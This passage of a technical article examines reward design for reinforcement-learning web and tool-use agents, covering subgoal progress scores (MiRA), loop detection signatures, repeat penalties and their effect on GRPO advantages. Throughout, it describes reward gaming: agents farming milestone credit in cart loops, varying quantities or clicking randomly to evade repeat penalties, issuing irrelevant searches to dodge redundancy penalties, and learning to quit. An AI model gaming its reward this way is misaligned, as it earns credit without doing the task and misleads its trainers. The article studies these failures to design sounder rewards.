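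*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that the guarantee still holds when the score depends on the history of states. This is correct if the history counts as part of the state, but then two visits to the same page are different states, and an agent that loops back to the page can have a different score than before. Because gains and losses in the score still cancel, an agent at 0.3 can gain at most another 0.7, however often it loops.

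The total milestone credit a ledger has given so far is one such score, Φ. Its undiscounted change at each step equals the credit the ledger gives at that step. It never falls, and it doesn't return to zero at the end. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) accordingly warns that a one-time milestone bonus stops repeated accumulation but can still change which trajectories training favors.

Developers also often retrain a learned score along with the agent. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on a 2012 result that the guarantee still holds when the score changes, provided that final states score zero. Bahrpeyma is more cautious, because the cancellation requires a state to have the same score on arrival and on departure. The two scores can differ if the program recalculates one with a newer model and keeps the other from an older one.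 And if the score depends on the agent's own parameters, the guarantee may not carry over to the original task. Scoring each stored attempt with a single version of the model at least preserves the cancellation within that attempt.

### MiRA's failure analysis and subgoals

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, whose test of reward weights came up earlier. The paper's training method, MiRA (Milestoning your Reinforcement Learning Enhanced Agent), rewards web agents for changes in progress.

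The researchers first classified failures with Gemini 2.5 Flash and fixed rules. They counted a failed attempt as "stuck midway" if its last few actions were identical or it kept repeating a short sequence of actions and states. The other categories were stopping at the wrong page, failing to make a reasonable attempt, and everything else. On 40 human-labelled examples, the classifier agreed with the human label on all ten stuck attempts and on 27 of the other 30.

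Getting stuck midway was the most common failure for the baseline models, occurring in 42% to 49% of all attempts. These figures are described in the paper's text as shares of failures, but the detailed figures for Gemini show that they are shares of attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in 48.4% of its attempts, which accounts for about 64% of its failures.

Gemini 2.5 Pro writes MiRA's subgoals. It receives the task and a screenshot of the first page, and must write exactly four steps. If the task is to find the total of an invoice, the steps are to open the invoices section, search for the invoice, open its details and find the total. The same model later checks which subgoals an attempt has completed.

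To find out whether the subgoals track real progress, the researchers compared them with success on a set of attempts:

- Of the attempts that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded (the precision).
- Of the successful attempts, 60% had completed every subgoal (the recall). The other 40% had skipped at least one, or the checker had missed it.
- The share of subgoals completed had an AUROC of 0.84. If one picks a successful and a failed attempt at random, the successful one has the higher share 84% of the time, counting ties as half.

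The subgoals are therefore a good measure of progress but a poor definition of success. However, the attempts came from an agent already trained with MiRA, so the figures may differ for an untrained agent.

### Turning subgoals into a progress score

A score that only rises when the agent completes a subgoal gives no reward for the steps in between. MiRA fills these gaps by drawing a straight line between subgoals. If an attempt has K subgoals and completes number j at step t_j, the label for a step t between t_j and t_{j+1} is

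p_t = [ j + (t − t_j) / (t_{j+1} − t_j) ] / K

In the paper's example of a successful attempt, the agent completes three subgoals at steps 2, 4 and 6, then scrolls, checks the result and exits at step 9. The progress label is 0.17 at step 1, 0.5 at step 3 and 0.67 at step 4. It would ordinarily reach 1 at step 6 and stay there, so the agent would earn nothing for its final checks. MiRA instead spreads the last rise, from 0.67 to 1, over steps 4 to 9, so the label is 0.80 at step 6 and 0.87 at step 7. This removes one way a progress reward can discourage an agent from checking its work.

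One drawback of the straight line is that it credits every step of a successful attempt, useful or not. If the agent opens a wrong page between two subgoals and comes back, the label keeps rising during the detour. The researchers reduced this problem in the initial training data by keeping only attempts with fewer than 15 steps and discarding those that repeated an identical action more than five times, but shorter loops could still get through.

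The researchers then trained a version of Gemma 3 12B, which the paper calls the potential critic, to predict the labels from the task, the current page and the list of previous actions. Its initial training data came only from successful attempts, because progress in a failed attempt may not lead to completing the task. That data therefore contained few loops and no attempts that stayed stuck, and nothing in it determines how the critic should score an agent that is going in circles. Because the score also depends on the action history, it could drift upwards during a loop, as in the 0.30 to 0.32 example. The researchers did not test for this.

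The reward at each step is

r′ = r + 0.3 × [P(next state) − P(current state)]

where r is the outcome reward and P is the predicted progress. This is the plain difference, and MiRA uses a discount of 0.9, so a loop between predicted scores of 0.3 and 0.4 would earn 0.003 per cycle. An agent that is on its way to finishing has no reason to collect this, because two steps of delay reduce the value of its outcome reward by 19%. For an agent that would fail anyway, the loop is slightly profitable.

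The reward formula also has no rule that sets the final score to zero. The paper proves that the discounted form preserves the best policy, but says its own method is a practical variant that doesn't meet the strict conditions. It still claims that subgoal rewards don't bias the agent away from completing the task. Its test of reward weights casts doubt on this, because success fell to 28.5% at a weight of 0.5 and 25.5% at 0.8, compared with 30.9% without subgoal rewards.

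A second critic, which learns only from success and failure, supplies the baseline for the advantage. MiRA alternates between collecting new attempts and training on stored ones, and each new round uses tasks similar to those the agent failed.

### Results and ablations

The researchers tested MiRA by training Gemma 3 12B and running it on WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a code repository. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example attempts, gave a success rate of 30.9%. Two earlier reinforcement learning methods, DigiRL and WebRL, reached 33.3% and 35.1%. MiRA reached 43.0%, completing about 13 more tasks than WebRL.

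MiRA beat WebRL by 13 to 14 percentage points on the code repository and the shop's administration site, but the two tied at 30.8% on map tasks. WebRL did better with a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, reaching 38.8%, so MiRA leads the best earlier result by about four points.

Agents got stuck in about 33% of attempts after supervised fine-tuning, 25% with WebRL and 21% with MiRA. Over the same training, the share of attempts that stopped at the wrong page rose to about 31%. The paper suggests that training rewarded agents for ending an attempt, and that the automatic judge often accepted the right page without checking the answer. Some attempts that would have looped now end with a wrong answer instead.

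The most relevant ablation removed only the potential critic. Success levelled off at about 35%, a drop of roughly eight percentage points attributable to losing the progress reward. Two other ablations changed the training update. Replacing its regression objective with a more common one reduced success to about 33%. Calculating advantages from one step at a time, without the full return, caused an early collapse to around 25%, followed by a recovery to just over 37%. Each figure is an average of three trials.

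These experiments are good evidence that rewarding progress helps, but they don't show that the difference form is responsible. None of them compared the difference form with a ledger using the same subgoals, with the discounted form, or with labels that jump at each subgoal. One-time credit might have worked as well.

Some of the benefit may not require a new reward. In a separate experiment without training, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a checklist of completed subgoals as it worked. Its success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%, and the share of stuck attempts fell from 48.4% to 39.9%. At least some loops seem to occur because the agent loses track of what it has done.

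### Choosing between a ledger and a progress difference

A ledger is the better default for a web agent trained with GRPO. It needs only a test for each milestone, while a progress difference needs a score for every state the agent might reach. A ledger also suits milestones that stop being true during a normal task, such as being on the search results page. If the agent goes back to that page to compare two kettles, the ledger deducts no reward, but a badly designed score might fall.

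Rewarding the change in progress is better than giving one-time milestone credit when the agent can destroy its own work. An agent filling in a spreadsheet might complete 40 rows correctly and then overwrite half of them. It would still have credit for all 40 in the milestone ledger, but a score based on the number of correct rows would fall by half. The program can calculate this score from the file, so the score returns to its old value whenever the file returns to its old state.

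Progress differences are also less sensitive to judge errors. A ledger makes a false pass permanent, but with an undiscounted difference, the agent loses the credit at the next correct verdict. Only the last verdict affects the return, so with the 2% error rate from the earlier example, the chance of undeserved credit at the end stays at 2% however long the attempt. The rewards for individual steps are still noisy, which matters if the training method assigns credit step by step.

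A single task can use both a milestone ledger and a difference reward. For the kettle, the ledger could reward the first visit to the product page, while the difference reward tracks the contents of the cart. The program should count each milestone in only one of them, or the agent will earn credit for the same progress twice.

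## Deciding when a page or tool call counts as a repeat

Under one-time credit and progress differences, an agent gains no reward by looping, but it doesn't lose any either. A repeat penalty subtracts reward for repeated steps, so the training program has to decide which steps are repeats. It may penalise a useful step because it resembles an earlier one (a false alarm), or fail to penalise a wasted step because some detail has changed (a miss).

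The result depends on the repeat signature, meaning the features that the program compares, and on how far back it looks for a match.

### Comparing addresses, calls and screenshots

The crudest test flags a step if it takes the agent to a web address it has already visited. The program first has to remove the parts of the address that don't affect the page, such as session tokens and advertising codes, and put the remaining parameters in a fixed order. But many sites change the page without changing the address. If a checkout asks for delivery details, then payment, then confirmation, all at one address, the test wrongly flags the payment and confirmation steps as repeats. It also misses a repeat if the agent reaches the same product page through two links with different addresses, such as one in the search results and one in a list of offers.

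Comparing tool calls also works for agents that don't use a browser. The program puts the arguments in a fixed order, removes extra whitespace and fills in default values, so that a mailbox search with the page set to 1 matches one that leaves the page number out. For a web agent, it should also replace element numbers with labels such as "Add to cart", because the numbers can change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Web GUI Testing* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a hint added at the top of a page shifts the numbering of everything below it, so the same number refers to a different button. Comparing calls alone wrongly counts a repeat when a coding agent fixes a bug and runs the same test command again. It also misses the repeat when an agent searches for "electric kettle" and then for "kettle electric".

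The program can instead compare screenshots from before and after an action, and flag the action if the screen didn't change. This catches the first click on a greyed-out button, while a test that looks for an earlier match can't catch the problem until the second click. The program should wait for the page to finish loading and mask clocks, advertisements and blinking cursors. The test wrongly flags actions whose effects don't show on the screen, such as saving a draft. It also misses every step of the cart loop, because each removal or addition changes the screen.

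### Comparing a call together with its result

A more precise signature combines the call with what came back. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, define a repeat this way. If a_t is the tool call at step t, o_t is the observation it returns, and κ is a function that normalises the call, the signature is

x_t = (κ(a_t), o_t)

Step t is a repeat if x_t = x_i for some earlier step i in the same episode. Normalisation removes differences in whitespace and argument order, but the observations must match byte for byte.

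One example comes from CodeGym, a set of programming puzzles that an agent solves through tool calls. The agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It asked for an unvisited server, starting from row 3 and column 0, and received the location (3, 0). It made the same request twice more and got the same answer, because it had never marked that server as visited. The second and third requests count as repeats. If the agent had marked the server before asking again, the answer would have been different and the request would not have counted as a repeat.

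In the kettle example, this rule flags 21 of the 22 steps wasted on the cart loop in the 11-cycle attempt, provided that the shop's pages come back unchanged. It doesn't flag the first removal because that step is new.

A live site rarely returns exactly the same page twice. A new timestamp, session token or advertisement is enough to make the program miss a repeat, so it has to normalise the result as well as the call. Loading a page twice without acting in between is a simple way to find details that change by themselves. But removing too much detail makes the program count changed pages as repeats. For example, if it replaces every number with a placeholder, a page with a reduced price looks the same as the original.

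The rule can also wrongly flag a repeat when the result contains too little information. Suppose a shop's tool returns only "OK" each time the agent increases the quantity by one. To go from one kettle to three, the agent makes the same call twice and gets the same result, although the second call also changed the order. The developer can prevent this by adding the cart's contents to the recorded result.

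Chen and colleagues tested stricter and looser matching when they collected examples of repeats for training. Without normalising the calls, they found 9,294 usable examples instead of 9,403, so normalisation made little difference in an environment with tidy function calls. When they accepted observations that were at least 90% similar, they found 10,265. They then trained agents on an equal number of examples from each set. The agent trained on the looser examples repeated itself less often but completed 20.0% of tasks, compared with 25.9% under the standard rule. A likely explanation is that the looser test labelled some useful steps as repeats. The evaluation had only 300 tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

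### How often a repeated call returns something new

What a call returns matters in deciding whether it counts as a repeat, because an agent often has a reason to make the same call twice. In the CodeGym experiments, 29.9% of the untrained agent's repeated calls returned new information. After Chen and colleagues trained the agent to avoid loops, 69.8% did.

They counted every step in three runs of the 300 test tasks and divided the repeated calls by whether the result was new.

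| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Steps counted | 13,504 | 4,204 |
| Repeated call, same result | 24.9% of steps | 2.5% of steps |
| Repeated call, new result | 10.6% of steps | 5.8% of steps |
| Share of repeated calls with a new result | 29.9% | 69.8% |

The informative share of repeats rose from 29.9% to 69.8% because training reduced uninformative repeats far more than informative ones. Per attempt, uninformative repeats fell from about 3.7 to 0.1, and informative ones from about 1.6 to 0.3. The agent did not check things more often, since informative repeats also fell from 10.6% to 5.8% of steps and attempts became much shorter.

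These figures are strong evidence against comparing calls alone. Of the steps that such a test would flag, about 30% returned something new for the untrained agent, and about 70% did for the trained agent. A call-only penalty therefore becomes less accurate as the agent improves, and by the end of training it mostly punishes steps that returned new information.

New information is not always useful, though. When the agent could see its full history, the odds of failure were about twice as high for tasks with an informative repeat as for those without one, and about 1.6 times as high for tasks with an exact loop. Harder tasks probably take more steps and so contain more repeats of every kind, which makes it hard to tell how many of the informative ones helped.

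A rule can reduce false alarms further by requiring a second sign that something is wrong. *VAGEN* (2025), which trains agents that reason about images, found that agents reused sentences that had earned a high reward, even when they were false. It deducts 0.1 only if a response is repetitive and its accuracy score is below 0.7, so an agent that repeats an accurate description is not penalized. This method needs a reliable measure of accuracy, which a web task may not have.

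### How far back to look

Chen and colleagues compare each step with the whole episode. The coding platform OpenHands is more lenient and treats an agent as stuck only when the same action has returned the same observation four times in a row. This rule allows an occasional retry, but it misses a loop that alternates between two actions, such as removing and adding a kettle.

The comparison can also restart at each stage of the task. *HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that divides its work into subgoals. In the household game ALFWorld, the agent may have to move one object and then another. The training program penalises a step if the agent has already taken the same action and received the same observation under the current subgoal. The agent can therefore return to the same cupboard for the second object without a penalty.

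This signature needs the same normalisation of calls and results as the whole-episode version. It still raises a false alarm if the agent reloads a slow page twice within one subgoal, and it misses repeats that fall under different subgoals. Because the agent decides when a subgoal is finished, it could avoid detection by declaring a new subgoal in slightly different words and continuing the same loop. Diao and colleagues have the agent review its earlier subgoals before it proposes another, which should make this less likely. Their subgoal penalties cover objects that aren't there and, in successful attempts, subgoals that end in a failure message, but not duplicate subgoals.

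When context is compressed, an agent may repeat a call after a summary has replaced the original record. In the CodeGym experiments with compression, 57.3% of the untrained agent's attempts contained a repeat. In 25.2% of all attempts, the agent repeated a call it could still see word for word. In another 32.1%, every call it repeated had been summarised. A penalty applies equally to both groups, although the second may need better summaries as much as better decisions.

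### Comparing learned page features

Live web pages seldom load twice with identical code, so exact matching is unreliable. WebRLED, built by Gu and colleagues, compares learned features instead. It explores websites to find bugs rather than to complete a task, so it is designed to reach as many different pages as possible.

WebRLED first removes scripts and other invisible elements from the page's code. Where a list contains items with identical structure, such as search results, it keeps one item, masks the text and records how many it removed. A neural network then turns the simplified page into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content and layout. A second network extracts the features that WebRLED uses for matching.

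The tool stores the features of every page it visits in a memory that it empties at the start of each episode. The reward for reaching a page is

r = 1 / √n

where n is the number of closely matching pages in the memory. Counting the current visit, the first visit to a page earns 1, the second about 0.71 and the third about 0.58. WebRLED multiplies this by a factor between 1 and 5, which is larger for pages unlike those it saw in earlier episodes.

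WebRLED rewards new pages, whereas the other rules penalize repeated ones. This suits a testing tool, but it would be a poor reward for an agent with a task. Revisits still earn reward, and 25 visits to a single page earn about 8.6 even without the extra factor. Visiting 25 different pages earns 25, so an agent asked to buy a kettle could earn more by browsing the whole shop than by buying one. A developer could keep the memory and turn the reward into a penalty of 1 − 1/√n, multiplied by a small weight. The first visit would then carry no penalty, and the penalty would grow slightly with each further visit.

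WebRLED's simplification of pages can cause a shopping agent's new page to be counted as a repeat. A page of ten kettles and a page of ten toasters may look almost the same after WebRLED masks the text and removes nine items from each. WebRLED can also miss a repeat when a cookie banner or an open menu changes the features enough to make an old page look new.

Gu and colleagues tested the per-episode memory by removing its reward and running the tool on six web applications. The full version was slightly slower at first because it revisited familiar pages at the start of each episode, but it eventually covered more of the applications' code and found more failures. The experiment supports rewarding novelty when the goal is exploration, but it doesn't measure how accurately the features identify a repeated page.

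### Small changes that escape the rule

An agent can avoid an exact-match penalty by changing a detail on every cycle. Suppose it adds 12 kettles to the cart, removes them, adds 11, removes those, and continues with one fewer each time. After 11 cycles, it adds one kettle and places the order. The shop confirms each change with a message such as "12 kettles removed", so no pair of call and result repeats.

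If the milestone test accepts any quantity and gives credit every time, this agent incurs no repeat penalty and keeps its return of 2.5. With one-time credit, its return is only 1.4, because the ledger prevents repeat credit without having to detect the loop.

The next table shows which steps each signature would flag. The first three behaviours waste steps, but the last is useful because the agent reloads its inbox and finds a new email.

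| Signature | Clicking a greyed-out button | Refilling the cart, same quantity | Refilling the cart, new quantity | Reloading the inbox, new email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same address | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Same call | yes | yes | removals only | yes |
| Unchanged screenshot | yes | no | no | no |
| Same call and result | yes | yes | no | no |
| Same call and result, one subgoal | yes | if the subgoal stays the same | no | no |
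| Similar page features | yes | yes | probably | probably |

Signatures that catch an agent changing a quantity to avoid the repeat penalty also tend to flag useful page reloads. A finer test protects more useful steps but is easier to evade. This is a good reason to combine an exact-match penalty with one-time milestone credit instead of relying on a penalty that also covers near matches.

Even with one-time credit, an agent can still have a reason to evade the repeat penalty. If each repeat lowers the reward by 0.05, a stuck agent can avoid that penalty at each step by clicking on different parts of the page, even if none of the clicks helps. This is sometimes an improvement, since the agent might hit the right button, but random clicking avoids the penalty just as a real search for a way out does.

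Published reports of trained agents learning to evade a repetition rule are hard to find, but the closest evidence is fairly reassuring. Chen and colleagues counted near-duplicate calls, in which the agent used the same tool with different arguments and either got an identical result or made only a small edit. These fell from 34.3% of the agent's actions to 19.0% after training, so the agent did not replace exact loops with slight variations. But exact loops fell much further, from 24.8% to 2.3%. Near-duplicates are also often useful work, and with the full history available, they were more common in tasks the agent solved.

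That agent learned from pairs of better and worse actions, which gives it less incentive to exploit loopholes than a penalty would. A smaller piece of evidence comes from an agent trained with a direct penalty on repeats. The researchers placed this agent at 250 points where the untrained agent had looped, and recorded its next action. The trained agent ended the task in 26.0% of cases, compared with 3.6% for the untrained agent. The share of actions other than the repeat, the recorded way out or ending the task fell from 45.2% to 32.0%. Trivial variations would belong to this group, so the penalty seems to have taught the agent to stop early more than to disguise its loops. But the experiment had no milestone rewards, so the agent had no milestone credit to gain by disguising them.

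Even when there is no penalty to evade, training can produce repetitive behaviour that an exact match would miss. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes research agents that come to overuse one tool or a fixed call template because doing so reliably meets the format requirements. If the agent fills in the template differently each time, an exact match counts every call as new.

### Measuring redundancy in search results

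Repeats are especially hard to detect in search agents by comparing calls, because the same query can be worded in so many ways. *DeepDive* (2025) measures the similarity of two queries by dividing the number of keywords they share by the number of distinct keywords across the two. "Electric kettle 1.7 litre" and "cheap electric kettle 1.7 litre" share four of five keywords and score 0.8, so adding a word doesn't make a query count as fully new. But "electric kettle" and "water boiler" score 0 despite their similar meaning, while "project budget 2025" and "project budget 2026" score 0.5 although they ask for different facts.

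Comparing the documents that a search returns avoids the problem of wording. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, subtract a penalty from the reward for each round of searching:

P_t = (documents in round t that also appeared in an earlier round) / (documents in round t)

If a search returns three documents and the agent has already seen two of them, the penalty is 2/3, regardless of how the agent phrased the query. The researchers introduced this rule after seeing agents make repetitive queries to confirm what they had already found. These queries used up the search budget and made false statements more common.

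The document test wrongly flags a search as a repeat if the search returns two documents the agent has already seen and a new one that answers the question. It also misses a repeat when the same article appears on another site, unless the program recognises that the texts match. An agent can avoid the penalty by searching for something irrelevant. For example, an agent looking for a kettle could search for the history of Belgium and get three new documents.

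*StepSearch* therefore combines the penalty with a reward for information gain. The documents needed to answer each question are known during training, and a search earns this reward only if its results match one of them more closely than any earlier result did. Searches that return irrelevant documents, or a needed document that was already found, earn little or nothing.

The experiments suggest that the information-gain reward improves answers more than the redundancy penalty does. Wang and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely its words matched the correct answer. With a small model, adding only the penalty to ordinary training raised the score by about 1 to 5 points across four sets of questions, while adding only the reward raised it by about 9 to 17. The penalty was more useful as part of the full method. Removing it from a larger model's training lowered the score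 by about 4 to 8 points on three of the sets and made no real difference on the fourth. None of these experiments compared document matching with query matching, so we can't tell from them how much the choice of signature contributed.

Other search agents combine or replace these tests. In *SimRec* (2026), which trains an agent to recommend products, a search counts as non-redundant only if the normalised query is new and the results include at least one new item. Simple rewording is therefore not enough, but a single new item in the results is enough to meet the second condition. *KnowGPO* (2026) gives a step credit only for the facts it newly establishes from a prepared list. A reworded query or an irrelevant document then earns nothing, but someone has to prepare a list for every question.

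The test for repeats matters even more when a reward depends on it. *SE-Search* (2026) gives an agent with a wrong answer more reward for each additional valid query, to encourage it to keep searching. An agent that doesn't know the answer can earn this reward with queries that differ just enough to count. *SE-Search* limits the length of queries, requires them to differ, and gradually reduces the reward during training.

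*SAAS* (2026) penalizes extra searches without deciding whether they repeat earlier ones. For a question that requires searching, it takes the fewest searches used by any correct attempt in the group and penalizes the other correct attempts for any searches beyond that number. If the minimum is three, an attempt that used five is penalized for two. Rewording a query doesn't avoid the penalty, since every search counts. But the attempt with the fewest searches may have skipped a check and guessed correctly, in which case the rule penalizes the others for making that check.

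## Making repeats cost something in training

Flagging a repeated step affects training only if the program uses the flag to change the update. The simplest change is to subtract some reward. The program can also leave the repeated step out of the update, reduce its credit in successful attempts, or train the model to prefer another action at the same point. These changes can all reduce looping, but some also teach the agent to give up early.

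### Subtracting reward at the repeated step

Let s_t be 1 if step t is a repeat and 0 if it isn't, and let p be the size of the penalty. The reward at step t becomes

r′_t = r_t − p × s_t

RLTR, a 2025 method that Chen and colleagues cite, adds a penalty of this kind for redundant tool calls.

What the agent learns from a repeat penalty depends on how the training method assigns credit. If GRPO sums the rewards over the episode, the penalty lowers the advantage of every step, so a useful search at step 2 loses as much credit as a pointless click at step 20. If each step instead gets credit for the rewards that follow it, the penalty lowers the credit of the repeat and the steps before it, but not the steps after it.

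Diao and colleagues confine the penalty to the repeated step. They give each step a score,

S_t = R + any penalties at step t

where R is 10 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. A repeat costs 0.1. The program then subtracts the mean step score of the group and divides by the standard deviation, so every step has its own advantage. The agent can retry once for free, because the penalty applies only when the same action and result occur for the third time under one subgoal.

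At this size, the penalty has little effect in a group with both successes and failures. Suppose all attempts have the same number of steps and half of them succeed. The mean score and the standard deviation are then both about 5. An ordinary step in a successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.00 and a repeated step gets +0.98, so training reinforces the repeat almost as strongly as the steps that completed the task.

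Diao and colleagues compared several penalty settings on ALFWorld. Penalising the second occurrence instead of the third made success fluctuate more late in training. A penalty of 0.2 helped early on but caused fluctuations later, while 0.05 did slightly worse than 0.1. These results are training curves from a single environment, so they are a reason to start with a small penalty and allow some repetition, but they don't show that 0.1 is right elsewhere.

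Their main ablation removed all the process penalties together, including those for badly chosen subgoals. The smaller model's success rate fell from 96.1% to 90.3% on ALFWorld and from 64.8% to 57.0% on ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. The model also took more steps on ALFWorld, 20.7 instead of 16.5. The penalties helped as a group, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of penalising repeats.

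*IACM-RL* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains tool-use agents to cope with users who change their minds, uses a much harsher rule. If the agent makes two identical calls in a row, the program sets the reward for the whole attempt to −2.0, whatever else the agent achieved. It subtracts 0.5 for each duplicate that isn't adjacent, but only beyond twice the number of calls the task requires.

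Because the rule sets the whole reward to a fixed value, further repetition after the first pair of identical calls adds no penalty. Total rewards can otherwise go as low as −4, so an attempt whose other penalties already add up to −3 would score better if the agent made the same call twice. The rule also compares only the calls, not their results, and it misses the cart loop, in which the agent alternates between removing and adding. Subtracting a fixed amount for each repeat avoids the first two problems.

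The results don't show whether the −2.0 rule works, because looping was too rare in these tests for a penalty to make much difference. Before any reinforcement learning, the agent made only about 0.6 duplicate or invalid calls per 100. After training, Zhu and colleagues measured 0.1 on familiar tools and 0.4 on new ones, and a baseline without their method for tracking the user's intent had the same rates.

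### Sizing the penalty for the kettle

In the cart loop, each cycle normally contains two repeats, one for removing the kettle and one for adding it again. If the agent earns the milestone reward of 0.1 every cycle, a penalty of 0.05 per repeat cancels the gain. In general, a cycle that earns b and contains k repeats has a negative net reward when the penalty per repeat, p, exceeds b/k. Under Roitman's flight-search recipe, where a cycle earns a net 0.28, the penalty would have to exceed 0.14.

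The first cycle is an exception because its removal step is new, so only the second step counts as a repeat. With a penalty of 0.05, the agent still gains 0.05 from that cycle. The penalty would have to exceed 0.1 to remove the gain.

The next table applies a penalty of 0.05 to the four earlier attempts. It assumes the stuck agent reaches the product page at step 5 and then clicks the greyed-out button 25 times, with the first click counting as new.

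| Attempt | Repeats | Return, milestones paid every time | Return, paid once | Advantage, paid once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 | +1.46 |
| Farm until the limit | 23 | 0.35 | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Farm for 11 cycles, then order | 21 | 1.45 | 0.35 | +0.38 |
| Stuck on the product page | 24 | 0.20 − 1.20 = −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Without one-time credit, farming and then ordering still earns slightly more than the direct route. With one-time credit, its return falls from 1.4 to 0.35, or to 0.3 if the program also flags the first removal. The penalty thus gives the agent a reason to prefer the shorter of two successful routes, which the ledger alone did not.

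GRPO still gives the farming attempt a positive advantage in this group, because two of the other attempts did worse. That advantage turns negative as the agent improves. For example, in a group with two direct purchases and two farming attempts, the direct purchases get +1.00 and the farming attempts get −1.00.

But 0.05 is too large in another respect. An agent that fills in the checkout form and gives up earns 0.4 in milestone credit, more than the 0.35 earned by the agent that looped and bought the kettle. To keep every success above every failure, the designer needs

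R − P > B

where R is the outcome reward, B the milestone budget and P the largest total penalty an attempt can receive. For the kettle, P must be below 0.6. A 30-step episode can contain at most 29 repeats, so a penalty of 0.02 per repeat satisfies the condition. Farming for 11 cycles and then ordering would return 0.98, well below the direct route and well above any failure.

The designer could instead keep the 0.05 penalty and cap the total at 0.5, but repeats after the tenth would then add no penalty. A smaller penalty is better if the program also uses one-time credit. The agent then earns nothing for reaching a milestone again, so even a small deduction means that looping lowers its total reward.

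### When every attempt fails

A small penalty can have a large effect after normalisation. Suppose four attempts fail without earning any milestone credit, and they contain 0, 1, 2 and 5 repeats, with a penalty of 0.05 per repeat.

| Repeats | Return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.07 |
| 1 | −0.05 | +0.53 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −0.25 | −1.60 |

These returns differ by far less than the 1.0 reward for buying the kettle, but the advantages are as large as those in a group with real successes. Making the penalty a hundred times smaller would leave the advantages unchanged, as with small milestone rewards.

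The attempt with no repeats gets the strongest reinforcement, solely because it has no repeats. The agent may have searched carefully and run out of time, or it may have ended the episode after one step, which is the surest way to avoid repeating anything. If a task is too hard for the agent, repeated updates like this can teach it to quit.

If a fifth attempt buys the kettle without repeating a step, for a return of 1.0, it gets an advantage of +1.96, and the advantage of the attempt that gave up changes to −0.27. The program could therefore apply the penalty only in groups with at least one success. But groups in which every attempt gets stuck would then again produce no update, and loops are a serious problem in those groups.

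A compromise is to set a minimum for the standard deviation. If GRPO divides by at least 0.5, the four failed attempts get +0.20, +0.10, 0 and −0.30. Training still discourages the loop, but the update is much weaker than one from a group with a clear success. A variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation has a similar effect.

Penalties for individual steps have the same problem in a different form. Suppose all eight attempts in one of Diao and colleagues' groups fail, 5% of the steps are penalised repeats, and there are no other penalties. Each repeat gets an advantage of about −4.4, and every other step gets about +0.23. Training then reinforces hundreds of steps from failed attempts only because they weren't repeats. In ALFWorld, the agent can't avoid penalties by quitting, because an episode ends only when the agent succeeds or reaches 50 turns, but many web agents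 can stop at any time.

Groups in which every attempt succeeds also magnify the penalty. If only one of four purchases contains a repeat, that purchase gets −1.73, like the "Buy now" purchase in the earlier example. The larger penalty is useful when the repeat was a pointless click, but harmful when the agent was checking its order.

### Reducing the credit for repeats

The program can avoid negative rewards by leaving repeated steps out of the update. Normally, the update for an attempt sums one term per step, which is the advantage times the direction that makes that step more likely. To drop the repeats, the program multiplies each term by 1 − s_t, which is zero for a repeat.

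In the successful farming attempt, this removes reinforcement from 21 of the 22 wasted steps and keeps it for the steps that found and bought the kettle. The model no longer learns the repeats from its own successes, though it isn't trained against them.

Dropping repeats from a failed attempt is counterproductive. When the agent is stuck on the product page, its clicks have a negative advantage, so training would normally make them less likely. Dropping 24 of the 25 clicks removes most of the training signal against the loop. The program should therefore drop repeats only where the advantage is positive, unless the training method uses only successful attempts.

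Dropping repeats is easy to combine with simple training methods. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that work from screenshots, using a method similar to REINFORCE, which makes the actions in an attempt more likely in proportion to the reward. In the most basic form of REINFORCE, with rewards of 1 and 0, failed attempts contribute nothing, so dropping repeats can only remove unwanted reinforcement.

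WebGym has nearly 300,000 training tasks on real websites. Training on it raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, from 26.2% to 42.9% on 1,167 test tasks from websites it had not seen in training. In one example, the model repeats the same action while looking for a product code before this training, but finds the code afterward. The gain reflects the whole training recipe and the large task collection, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dropping repeats.

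A gentler option is to reduce the credit instead of removing it. *Intern-S2-Preview* describes a rule of this kind for shortening long answers, which developers could adapt to repeats. It applies only to attempts with a positive advantage, and only if they make up a large enough share of the group. Each of these attempts gets a weight

w_i = α + (1 − α) × [1 − (L_i − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)]^γ

where L_i is the length of the answer, and L_min and L_max are the shortest and longest lengths among the attempts with positive advantages. The shortest gets a weight of 1 and the longest a weight of α. The exponent γ controls how quickly the weight falls between them. The program multiplies each advantage by its weight and then scales them all up so that their total stays about the same.

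To apply the rule to loops, a developer could replace the length L_i with the number of repeats. With one-time credit and no penalty, the direct purchase and the farming purchase both had an advantage of +1.00. If α is 0.2, the direct purchase's advantage rises to +1.67 and the farming purchase's falls to +0.33. The advantages of the two failed attempts don't change.

The rule doesn't penalize failed attempts for their length, because they can fail for many reasons and a penalty could discourage useful exploration. Exempting failed attempts from a repeat penalty makes sense for the same reason, and it also avoids giving the agent an incentive to quit. But a program that also gives milestone credit should use success, rather than positive advantage, to decide which attempts to penalize, because a failed attempt can have a positive advantage if the other attempts made less progress.

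In a test on a smaller version of the model, training with the length rule produced similar rewards and much shorter answers. This is encouraging, but shorter answers don't necessarily mean fewer repeated actions in an episode. The rule also gives no signal against loops when every attempt fails, so it suits an agent that can already complete many of its tasks.

### Training on pairs of actions

A penalty makes a repeated action less likely but does not identify a better one. When the agent repeats a call, Chen and colleagues look for a better action later in the same attempt. They take the first one that is neither a repeat nor the same call, and train the model to prefer it.

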